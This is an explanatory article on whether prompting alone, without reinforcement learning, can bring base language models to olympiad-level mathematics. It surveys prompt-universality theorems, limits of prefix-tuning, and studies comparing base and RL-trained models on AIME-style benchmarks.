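# Can prompting alone bring a language model to olympiad-level mathematics, and why are good prompts hard to find?

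## What exactly is being asked, and what counts as prompting alone?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than a hundred countries have nine hours to solve six hard problems and write a proof for each. In July 2025, experimental AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored enough for a gold medal, as Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reported, and in 2026 other systems scored full marks. As far as anyone has disclosed, every language model that has reached gold had first gone through reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a model attempts problems and its weights change so that rewarded attempts become more likely. Without this training, could a model that has only learned to predict text produce the same proofs if given the right prompt?

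The answer depends a good deal on what the prompt may include, how many tries the model gets, which exam it takes, and what its training text contained.

### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

A language model is a large function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model with only this kind of training is called a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for one, which few developers publish. Its developers pretrained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it on 100 billion tokens from a more selective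 mix, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to lengthen the texts it can handle.

To get a response, a program feeds the prompt to the model, draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and feeds the lengthened text back in, until the model produces an end marker or hits a length limit. If the prompt is x and the response consists of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of that response is

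p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The same prompt therefore yields different responses on different draws, so we can give only the probability that a response is correct. A prompt could have a large effect because x appears in every factor of the formula, so a few words at the start can change everything after them.

A base model predicts the text likely to follow a problem, which may not be a solution. On the web, an olympiad problem may precede a full solution, the next problem on the sheet, or a forum post asking for hints, and a base model spreads its probability over all of these. Some of a base model's apparent weakness at mathematics may only reflect that it often continues with something other than a solution.

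Mid-training is the selective late stage in the Olmo recipe. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and the final tuning that uses more specialised data (code, mathematics, text formatted as instructions) mixed with some general text. It is shorter than pretraining and longer than the final tuning. The training objective is still next-token prediction, so a mid-trained model still counts as a base model. In a controlled experiment on synthetic reasoning tasks, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest unfamiliar tasks, with the same computing budget.

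RL for mathematics usually takes a form that *Tulu 3* (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program that checks the answer replaces a learned model of human preferences. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied it directly to a base model. For each question they sampled 16 responses. A response earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, plus a reward for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format. The algorithm then compared each response with the rest of its group:

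advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 responses are right, the mean reward, ignoring format, is 0.25. Each right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the right responses more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward, so the question provides no training signal for correctness. The training run took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about five million sampled responses in total. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American contest with short numerical answers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

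### The ladder of interventions

Several measures lie between asking a base model a question and putting it through five million graded attempts. The table is ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Intervention | What someone supplies | Prompting? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A sentence such as "Think step by step", placed with the problem | Strict sense |
| Worked demonstrations | Solved problems, placed ahead of the new one | Strict sense |
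| Token cue | One or two fixed tokens as the start of the model's own response | Strict sense |
| Repeated sampling with selection | Many responses to one prompt, and a rule for choosing among them | Loose sense only |
| Scaffold | A program that calls the model several times with different prompts, for example to solve, check and repair | Loose sense only |
| Trained vectors or adapters | Extra numbers, fitted by training, that work alongside the frozen weights | Border case |
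| Full weight training | New values for the weights themselves, by RL or otherwise | No |

In the strict sense, prompting means one fixed text and one sampled response. Whoever writes the text must finish it before seeing the exam and use it for every problem. Without that condition the question is trivial, because the prompt could contain a finished proof for the model to copy.

A token cue may look like a cheat, since it puts words into the response. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, who study such cues, split the probability of a response into the probability of its opening c and the probability of what follows:

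p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c).

Supplying the opening, called prefilling, removes the first factor and leaves the second unchanged. For a base model, the boundary between prompt and response is only a position in one continuous text, so a cue counts as a prompt just as an instruction does.

In the loose sense, prompting alone includes any use of a model whose weights stay frozen, even with extra computation and a judge to assess its answers. Guo and colleagues raised their trained model's AIME score from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent without changing its weights, by sampling repeatedly and using a simple count to pick the most common answer. When the judge is a human expert, or another model trained with RL, some of the credit for the final proof belongs to the judge. A scaffold built around an RL-trained model also counts as prompting in the loose sense, but its results are little evidence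 of what base models can do.

Trained vectors and adapters are better counted as a small amount of training than as prompting. They technically meet the loose definition, because the original weights do not change, but an optimiser has fitted new numbers to examples, and those numbers need not correspond to any words.

### Short answers and proofs

Most evidence about base models comes from exams whose answers are single values, which a short program can mark. The Mathematical Association of America runs one of these, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions in three hours, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. Another is HMMT, a tournament organised by Harvard and MIT students. Its individual tests have ten problems in 50 minutes, all with single values as answers, according to HMMT's *Testing Information*. The HMMT (2025) rules for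 the February contest require exact, simplified answers and normally give no partial credit.

Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and four and a half hours to solve them. Each solution earns a whole number of points up to seven, for a maximum total of 42. In 2025, 72 of the 630 contestants won gold, which required at least 35 points. The cutoff varies with the difficulty of the paper and the strength of the field. The IMO's *Results* put it at 29 in 2024 and 24 in 2021. Epoch AI (2025), a research institute, called medals a fickle measure of AI for this reason, and also because problems that are hard for humans are not always hard for machines. A steadier target is the 2025 cutoff of 35 points on a paper the model has not seen, which in practice means five complete proofs out of six.

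A high AIME score does not guarantee a high IMO score, mostly because the AIME marks only final answers while the IMO marks proofs. Some IMO problems ask for a quantity or a formula, but Epoch AI explains that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one of the seven points. A model that works out small cases, spots the pattern and states the right formula would get full marks for an AIME problem but at most that one point at the IMO. Other IMO problems simply ask for a proof of a given statement. The work is also longer, with 90 minutes per problem against 12 on the AIME, and some of the proofs that OpenAI published from its 2025 IMO attempt ran to five or ten pages.

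Proofs are also harder to check than final answers. Sheryl Hsu, a member of the OpenAI team, told Scientific American that proof-based mathematics "isn't trivial to evaluate". A majority vote can choose among 16 responses that each end in a number, but 16 proofs will be 16 different texts that somebody has to read. The same difficulty affects training. Guo and colleagues used competition problems up to international olympiad level but left out proofs because they could not easily determine whether a proof was correct. As a result, proof-writing lagged behind short-answer performance. According to Epoch AI, shortly before the 2025 IMO the best general-purpose models could solve only two of the six problems on that year's USAMO, the American proof contest with the same format, even after heavy RL on short answers.

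### One try or many

Two measures turn up throughout this literature. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled response is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model solves a problem one time in fifty, its pass@1 on that problem is 2 per cent, its pass@50 is 64 per cent and its pass@200 is 98 per cent. If it never solves a second problem, its average over the two is 1 per cent with one try and 49 per cent with 200, and more samples can never raise it above 50 per cent.

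Pass@k counts a correct response even if nobody has picked it out. On a short-answer exam, it also counts lucky guesses. A program that guesses whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random has a pass@1000 of 63 per cent on any AIME question. A correct proof is much harder to guess, but someone still has to find it among the k responses.

Strict prompting has to be judged by pass@1, and to win gold at the IMO it has to succeed on nearly every problem. If all six problems were equally hard, which is unrealistic, and a prompted model proved each with probability q, its chance of at least five complete proofs would be 6q⁵(1 − q) + q⁶. That is about 66 per cent when q is 80 per cent, and about 11 per cent when q is 50 per cent. A prompt that made a base model prove half of all olympiad problems at the first attempt would therefore usually miss gold, even though it would be an astonishing discovery.

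### What "without reinforcement learning" can mean

In 2026, a base model is rarely free of RL's influence. Developers now include reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, in mid-training data, and many of those traces come from models trained with RL. In the mid-training mix that Ettinger and colleagues describe, about 8 per cent of the tokens are synthetic "thinking" data and another 6 per cent or so are instruction data. The sources of the thinking data include QwQ and Gemini, and OpenAI's o4-mini, an RL-trained reasoning model, wrote some of the traces made specially for the mix. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a mid-training stage built entirely from public post-training and reasoning collections.

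Such data can end up in training even when developers try to leave it out. Guo and colleagues report that they trained their base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But they found that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and concluded that the base model may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly.

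The phrase can mean narrowly that nobody has run RL on this model's own weights, or broadly that its training text also contains nothing from an RL-trained model. The narrow meaning is more workable because anyone can check it against a training recipe, while the broad one is nearly impossible to check for a model trained on recent web text. But the narrow meaning limits what a success would prove. If a base model had trained on a lot of o4-mini's written reasoning and a prompt got it to produce gold-medal proofs, the prompt would have replaced an RL run on that model, but the earlier RL on o4-mini would still have contributed through that text. Any result on a base model should therefore come with a description of the model's training text.

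### Three questions in one

"Can prompting alone do it?" combines three questions that may have different answers. The first is whether any text, however long or strange, would make a given base model write five correct proofs out of six. The second is whether a person or a program could find that text in a feasible number of tries. The third is whether anyone could tell which text it was if it were already in a list of candidates.

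Someone can try a better prompt for olympiad proofs and not notice that it is better. Suppose a prompt raises a base model's chance of a complete proof on some problem from zero to one in 500. That would be real progress and a starting point for further improvement. But someone who tested the prompt with 100 responses would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no correct proof, and would have to read all 100 failed attempts to find that out.

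## Must a prompt that works exist?

A base model would certainly earn full marks at the IMO if its prompt contained the six proofs and an instruction to copy out the one that answers the question. Strict prompting excludes this prompt by requiring the text to be finished before the exam, but that rule only restricts what people can do. The set of all possible texts still includes one with correct proofs for next year's six problems, and somebody could already have typed it by luck. In the usual mathematical sense of "exists", the answer is therefore still trivially yes.

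To make the question interesting, a single prompt has to work for a large supply of problems, and it has to be too short to hold all their solutions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, worked out how the number of problems and the length trade off. (A hard prompt is one made of ordinary tokens.) Suppose someone picks a prompt of at most L tokens, from a vocabulary of T, because it does well on N sample problems. With probability 1 − δ, its success rate on new problems of the same kind will lie within ε of its rate on the sample, provided that

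N ≥ (√(8L ln(T+1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ)))² / ε².

For a 100-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a margin of ten percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, N is about 945,000, which is probably more problems than all the world's olympiads have ever set. This is a worst-case figure. By a companion theorem, if the sample has only six problems, then for a suitably built model some three-token prompt will usually solve all six but fail on at least 90 per cent of the problems they were drawn from.

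Fixing the prompt before drawing the problems prevents anyone from tailoring it to the sample, so ordinary sampling statistics apply, and about 185 fresh problems give the same ten-point margin. The timing rule therefore matters for testing whether a prompt works, but the limit on length and the large supply of problems keep the claim that such a prompt exists from being trivial.

### Who does the mathematics?

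Many prompts fall between a bare instruction and a full solution, and they differ in how much of the proof the prompt's author has already done. A famous problem from the 1988 IMO illustrates the range. The task is to prove that if a and b are positive integers and ab + 1 divides a² + b², then the quotient k is a perfect square.

In the standard proof, we suppose that k is not a square and take the pair with the smallest sum among those that give this k, with a ≥ b. Then a is a root of the quadratic x² − kbx + b² − k = 0. The other root, kb − a, is a positive integer smaller than a, so replacing a with it gives a pair with a smaller sum, which is a contradiction.

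If the prompt contains that proof, the model only copies it, and the prompt's author has done all the mathematics. A prompt could instead give only the key lemma, that if (a, b) produces k, then so does (kb − a, b). The model would still have to work out that the lemma allows a descent, check that the new number is positive and smaller, and write up the proof. The model would be doing real work, but the inventive step would have come from the author.

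With a one-line hint such as "Fix k and look for a smaller solution," the author chooses only the method, and the model has to find the quadratic itself. One well-known attempt at the 2025 IMO used hints of about this size on two of the problems. The author must have seen the problem to choose well, so this is not strict prompting. But the choice may be easy to automate. If the hint comes from a list of 50 standard methods, a program can run the model once with each hint and pass the results to a judge, which is prompting in the loose sense.

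A general handbook of methods is legitimate even in the strict sense. Its author writes it before the exam, perhaps with a page on this kind of descent, and gives about as much help as an olympiad coach does. The model still has to choose the page that applies and carry out the method. But a handbook with tens of thousands of solved problems is more like the trivial prompt, since a new exam question may closely resemble one of them.

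A bare instruction, such as "Give a complete and rigorous proof," contains no mathematics, so if a model succeeds with it on a new problem, the ability was already in the weights. The 1988 problem would be a poor test because its solution is widely available online and a model could reproduce it. The useful question is therefore whether a short handbook or bare instruction that works exists.

### The theorem that prompting can compute anything

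There is a theorem that seems to answer it. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that prompting is Turing-complete, which means roughly that the right prompt can make a model compute anything that any computer program can. Their model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. In full, the theorem is that there exist a finite set of tokens, one finite transformer Γ, and two simple coding schemes called tokenize and readout, such that for every computable function φ there is a prompt π with

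readout(generate(π · tokenize(x))) = φ(x) for every input x on which φ is defined.

Inputs and outputs are strings of 0s and 1s, the dot joins two texts end to end, and "generate" is what Γ writes after the text it receives. Γ and the coding schemes are the same for every function, and the prompt is the same for every input. As Qiu and colleagues point out, a finite prompt cannot contain the answers to infinitely many inputs, so this prompt is different from the trivial one.

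In the proof, the prompt is a computer program. The researchers define a simple machine with two endless tapes of 0s and 1s and a few instructions: move left or right on a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a given digit, or halt. An alphabet of 23 tokens is enough to write any program for this machine and record its run. They then set the weights of Γ by hand so that it acts as an interpreter.

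Γ logs each step of the run in the text it writes. To determine the next step, it looks back over the prompt and the log to find the next instruction, its position on each tape, and the digit there. When the program halts, Γ writes the result. A program that needs t steps on an ordinary Turing machine takes Γ on the order of t log t tokens. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, though the numerical precision Γ needs grows only slowly with the length of the run. It also assumes a simplified form of attention, the operation by which a transformer looks back at earlier text.

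So there is a prompt that makes Γ solve olympiad problems. Two candidates are programs that Γ would only execute. The first goes through all strings in order of length, checks each against the rules of a formal proof language, and stops at the first valid proof. It would eventually succeed on every provable problem, but finding a proof of 1,000 characters in a 50-symbol alphabet could mean checking up to about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings. The second simulates one of the models that won gold, weights included. That prompt would run to billions of tokens, and its mathematical ability would come from the reinforcement learning that produced those weights.

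Γ is also a purpose-built interpreter. The theorem establishes that there is at least one transformer with a prompt for each function. It does not cover base models, whose weights have already been trained to predict text.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) partly answer that objection in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They got a trained model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, to do the same kind of job. Their computer keeps its memory in one long string. At each step the model reads two neighbouring symbols, a rule determines one or two symbols to add to the end of the string, and the reading window moves along by one. They proved that 2,027 rules over 262 symbols are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Then they found a single system prompt that got Gemini to apply every rule correctly.

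This needs a modified way of generating text, because ordinary generation puts each new token directly after the text the model has just read. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also a chat model, not a base model. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that trained weights as such prevent universal computation. It doesn't add any mathematical knowledge to the model, since whoever writes the program in the memory string still has to know how to prove things.

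### What a prefix cannot change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, start from the other end and ask what a prompt can do to a transformer whose weights are already fixed. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. In an attention layer, each position i takes a weighted average over the positions it can see. The weight on position j is

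Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ),

where the score sᵢⱼ depends on the vectors at i and j and on the layer's fixed weights. The output at position i is tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ, where xⱼ is the vector at position j and V is a fixed matrix.

Now put one extra vector p in front, at position 0. It adds a term to the denominator and leaves the numerators alone, so the new weights on the original tokens are

A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (1 − A′ᵢ₀),

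where A′ᵢ₀ is the weight that now goes to the prefix. Suppose some position had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three words of a problem, and the prefix takes half the total. The weights on the words become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first word still counts twice as much as the second. The output becomes

t′ᵢ = A′ᵢ₀ V p + (1 − A′ᵢ₀) tᵢ.

The prefix shrinks the original attention output and adds a vector in the direction V p. The words of the problem affect the size of that vector but not its direction. A longer prefix provides more directions, at most one per prefix vector, but still leaves the ratios of attention between the content tokens unchanged. Training the model's weights can change the attention scores, and so can make a position attend to different words.

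The vector p can come from a token or from training. Soft prompting trains such vectors at the input, and prefix-tuning trains them at every layer. Both are at least as powerful as text prompts, so any limit on them also applies to text prompts.

Petrov and colleagues tested what this means for skills. They trained small transformers on lists of digits, then fitted a prefix for a target task.

| Tasks in pretraining | Target task | Accuracy with the fitted prefix |
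|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | Sort descending | 0% |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Any one of the four | 90–98% |
| The same four | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93% |
| The same four | Replace each digit by the number of times it occurs | 1% |

Training all the weights brought the network to 85 per cent on the descending sort, so the task was not too hard for it. In a four-layer model, a small adapter to the weights reached 92 per cent on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters got 0, so the prefix's size alone does not explain its failure.

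The four-task model is a fair small-scale version of a base model, which also has to predict what kind of text comes next. Without a prefix, nothing indicated which task was wanted, and the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix that selected one task raised accuracy to over 90 per cent without adding any skill. A prefix could also chain two skills that the model had never combined in training, but it could not supply a missing skill, as the counting task showed. The main question is whether an olympiad proof is more like the chained task or the counting task, and experiments on lists of digits cannot settle it.

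The limit is also less strict in a large model than the formulas suggest. They hold exactly only for a single attention layer whose other inputs stay the same. In a deeper model, the push from one layer changes the inputs to the next, which can change the attention pattern there. Petrov and colleagues show that these changes take a restricted form when there are two attention layers with nothing between them, but leave open whether this extends to large language models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) measured attention in real language models and found that fitted prefixes altered the pattern substantially, and that longer prefixes altered it more. The prefixes still performed badly, so there must be another cause.

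Mathematical reasoning offers another way around the limit. In the digit experiments, the model wrote its answer immediately. A model that works through a problem at length adds thousands of its own tokens, and every later token can attend to them. A prompt that changes the first line of the working therefore changes the content that later tokens attend to, and theorems about attention over fixed content don't cover this case. The interpreter Γ also depends on writing intermediate steps. Qiu and colleagues note that without them, transformers cannot even compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s).

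### The later universality results

The same three Oxford researchers soon published a result that seems to contradict their earlier one. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. The two results are compatible because the new one assumes that suitable weights were chosen beforehand. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) object that training may never find the weights that the earlier universality results rely on.

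Hsu and Lai remove the dependence in a surprising way. They take a one-layer transformer with random weights and no training at all, and show that a suitable soft prompt makes it approximate any reasonably smooth function. Each of the n prompt vectors stores a sample point xᵢ and the function's value yᵢ there. The weights K(x, xᵢ) in the attention layer come out larger for sample points closer to the query x, so the output is close to

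Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

a weighted average of the stored values. In effect the prompt is a table and the transformer interpolates between its entries. This is the trivial prompt again, in continuous form, and it gets expensive quickly. For a typical smooth function of ten variables, the error shrinks roughly as n to the power −1/6, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many vectors. And if a random network will do, the existence of such a prompt cannot be evidence of anything a model learned in pretraining.

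Soft prompts can store real numbers to any precision, which ordinary tokens can't. For text prompts, Yu and colleagues prove mostly negative results. For some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to produce every possible set of answers, even if the prompt's length grows as any fixed power of the answers' length. A very long prompt also outweighs the question, so the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions of equal length that end in the same token. A handbook could therefore be too long to be useful, although the theorem doesn't specify the length at which this happens for any real model.

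Their result on short prompts is most relevant to bare instructions. If the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, then for long enough answers the prompt makes almost no difference to the average log-probability per token. They conclude that short prompts do little for long tasks, which seems too strong for olympiad proofs. A gain of 0.01 per token would count as almost no difference, yet it multiplies the probability of a 5,000-token proof by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The theorem also concerns one particular answer, whereas IMO markers accept any correct proof. And a few words at the start may move the model from one kind of text to another.

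### The best argument that a prompt exists

A more promising argument treats the prompt as evidence. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe an ideally trained text predictor as a mixture of specialists, one for each task τ that produced some of the training text:

p(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, τ) · P(τ | text), summed over all tasks τ.

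As the text goes on, weight shifts to the tasks that best explain it. If the target is a single task that had any positive probability in pretraining, then some long enough sequence of ordinary tokens puts nearly all the weight on that task. The model then predicts as well as if the task had been specified from the start.

Base models learn from web text that includes olympiad solutions by excellent mathematicians. On this view, the right prompt would make it overwhelmingly likely that such a mathematician wrote the next page. This is a good reason to expect that prompts can do a lot, and it fits the digit experiments well.

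But the argument assumes that the specialist P(next token | text, τ) can solve new problems, since it would have to do so to predict what a gold medallist would write about them. An ideal predictor has that specialist by definition, but a real one may have learned only the medallist's style. The perfect prompt would then produce a confident-sounding solution in the right format with a false step in the middle. Genewein and colleagues themselves list limited data, limited model capacity and imperfect training as reasons real models may fall short of the ideal.

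They also found limits in a setting simple enough to calculate. They trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with its own random bias, and then looked for prefixes that would adapt the networks to a particular coin. For a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time, a prefix of six ordinary tokens, each a flip, was not quite enough. After one head in six flips, an ideal predictor puts the chance of heads at (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 25 per cent, and after no heads it puts it at 12.5 per cent. A soft prompt of six fitted vectors reached the best possible performance. When the target was an even mixture of a 20 per cent coin and an 80 per cent coin, no prefix of either kind was optimal, because flips that are evidence for one coin are evidence against the other. Changing the weights could solve that case.

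Nobody has proved whether a prompt that works exists for a real base model and real olympiad problems. The universality theorems put the mathematics into the prompt, while the mixture argument assumes that it is already in the weights. The negative theorems apply to single layers, or to lengths that nobody has calculated for an actual model. Together, these results support the claim that if a base model has the necessary methods and can chain them over several pages, a fairly short text that gets it to do so probably exists. If the model lacks one of the methods, the prompt has to teach it, and it is uncertain whether a model can learn a new method from a few pages of text.

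Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a working prompt exists for a given transformer is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly, but no known efficient method always finds a working prompt or shows that there is none. This too is a worst-case result, which relies on specially constructed transformers, and the problem might be easier for a trained model. In practice, people have to run the model and read what it writes. Five sound proofs on a new olympiad paper, from a short prompt fixed in advance, would be very strong evidence that a working prompt exists, while a thousand failed prompts would be much weaker evidence that none does.

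## Do base models already produce olympiad solutions if sampled often enough?

Even without knowing how to improve a prompt, a researcher can run a plain one thousands of times and look for correct solutions. If any turn up, the ability is already in the weights, and a better prompt might only need to make those solutions more common. Even fairly small base models produce some correct answers this way on contest problems with short answers. No published experiment seems to have tried the same with full IMO proofs.

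### Where base models overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their RL-trained versions. The mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to the 2024 AIME. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 tries at each problem.

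With one try, the RL-trained models did better, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 tries. Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through an RL run on olympiad-level problems with checkable answers. All figures are percentages.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
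|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

RL quadrupled the one-try score (pass@1) on the training problems, while the share of problems that the model could solve in 256 tries (pass@256) fell slightly. To see how both can happen, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of tries, and RL raises that rate to 80 per cent on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises from 2 to 40 per cent, and pass@256 falls from 99 to 50 per cent.

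On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. For two of the problems, Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the RL-trained model's responses were under the base model, and found that the base model was already likely to write them. They concluded that RL makes a model reach solutions more efficiently but adds no new ones.

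If that is right, a prompt, like RL, would only have to raise the probability of solutions that the base model already writes occasionally.

### How much of it is luck?

With 256 tries, blind guessing finds an AIME answer 23 per cent of the time. To guard against this, Yue and colleagues had the base model answer the AIME problems without working, dropped the ones it occasionally got right, and found a similar pattern on the remaining 18. They also tested programming tasks, where a lucky guess has almost no chance of passing every test, and the base models overtook there too.

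The third precaution was to read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model got right less than 5 per cent of the time. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Seven AIME problems were in this group. One case was unclear, and the researchers found sound working for five of the other six. The RL-trained model did about as well, with 23 of 25 on the word problems and four of six on the AIME.

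Six problems is a small sample, and "sound" was a lenient standard. In one of the two base-model responses that Yue and colleagues print as correct, the task is to find how many of 900 residents own all four items. After two failed attempts, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805, also 100 too low. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is correct. This response would get full marks on the AIME but probably not at an olympiad.

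Luck also matters in a newer comparison. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 120 AIME problems to the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model and to a version they had trained with RL. With one try per problem, the base model solved 10.3 per cent and the RL version 19.8. With 128 tries the scores were 52.5 and 57.1, and with 256 they were nearly equal, at 61.6 and 61.4. Going from 128 to 256 tries therefore added 9.1 points to the base model's score. Luck alone would have added 5.7 points if every failed response had ended in a random number from 0 to 999, the range of AIME answers. That figure is probably too high, because real wrong answers repeat. But the base model's answers varied more than the RL version's, with 9.4 different ones per 16 responses against 8.0, so it had more chances to hit the right number by accident. The programming results are therefore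 better evidence than the AIME results that base models catch up.

### Would more reinforcement learning change the picture?

The RL runs in these comparisons were small. The longest in the table above had 450 steps and 2,000 training problems, whereas DeepSeek-R1's had 10,400 steps. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger runs would overtake the base model. Their data also don't uniformly support their conclusion. They tried six RL algorithms on the same 7-billion-parameter model, and at 256 tries, three of the six trained models scored very slightly higher than the base model on new olympiad-level problems. All six did so on MATH500, an easier benchmark on which nearly all scores were above 96 per cent.

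Ordinary RL is likely to stall at the edge of a model's ability because problems that the model always fails provide no training signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tried to get round this by sampling each problem 256 times to find those the model barely solved or just failed to solve. It then trained the model on solutions that a stronger model had written for about 20 of these problems, and ran RL afterwards. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models had risen by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. This is a real gain at large k, but it doesn't show what RL can do alone, since the models may have learned the missing methods from the stronger model's solutions.

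Zhang and colleagues found a different reason to doubt that RL only makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely. They let the base model write and substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4 per cent of positions. This hybrid solved 67.5 per cent of the AIME problems in 256 tries, clearly more than the RL-trained model alone. Its lead over the base model was nearly as large but statistically uncertain. The RL-trained model's score with many tries therefore understates what it learned, because training also made its responses less varied. Zhang and colleagues add that this does not show that RL creates solutions the base model could never have written.

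As of late 2026, the claim that ordinary RL mostly raises how often a model finds solutions it could already produce has held up fairly well for small models and modest runs. Nobody has publicly tested it on the much larger runs behind the gold-medal systems.

### Problems that a thousand tries do not solve

Standard benchmarks don't show a base model's limits well, because the model solves most of the problems with enough tries. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) collected problems that base models still fail to solve. They started from 53,682 contest-style problems and kept only those with whole-number answers. They then removed the ones that a small reasoning model solved within 16 tries, and checked the answers to a sample of the rest against stronger models. Finally, they ran about twenty open models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 1,024 tries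 per problem. That left 181 problems that at least one model never solved, including 41 never solved by any of the eleven models that researchers commonly use as starting points for RL.

These 41 problems are not especially hard for people. GPT-5 rated their difficulty on a ten-point scale, with a median of 4 and none above 6.5. A small base model can therefore lack something needed for a fairly routine problem, not just for an olympiad one.

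Mayilvahanan and colleagues then asked what kind of training helps. Four RL-trained models solved between 5 and 21 per cent of the problems that their starting models had failed to solve. Two of the four came from a project that used unusually long RL, which other researchers cite as evidence that longer training expands what a model can do. One of these solved 7.8 per cent, and the other, a version with more training, solved 9.6 per cent. Two models that had instead learned from a stronger model's written reasoning solved 59 and 66 per cent. The comparison is rough because the training set-ups differed a lot, but Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model's text raised the whole pass@k curve.

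Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. A problem that a model solves one time in 2,000 will go unsolved in 1,024 tries about 60 per cent of the time, and a second batch of 1,024 from the unchanged model would then have about a 40 per cent chance of solving it. With 95 per cent confidence, 1,024 failures in a row show only that the success rate is below about 0.3 per cent. They don't rule out a rate of one in ten thousand, which for prompting is very different from zero.

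### What the newest base models score

Larger and more recent base models do far better. NVIDIA's report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), says its 120-billion-weight base model solved 16 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME (53.3 per cent) with 32 tries. Two rival base models of similar size got 30 and 20 per cent. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex compared its own base model with NVIDIA's and one from the Qwen family, using prompts with no worked examples.

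| Exam | Tries | Yandex's AliceAI base (80 billion) | Qwen3.5 base (35 billion) | Nemotron 3 Super base (120 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 32 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| HMMT February 2026 | 32 | 96.9% | 87.9% | 66.7% |
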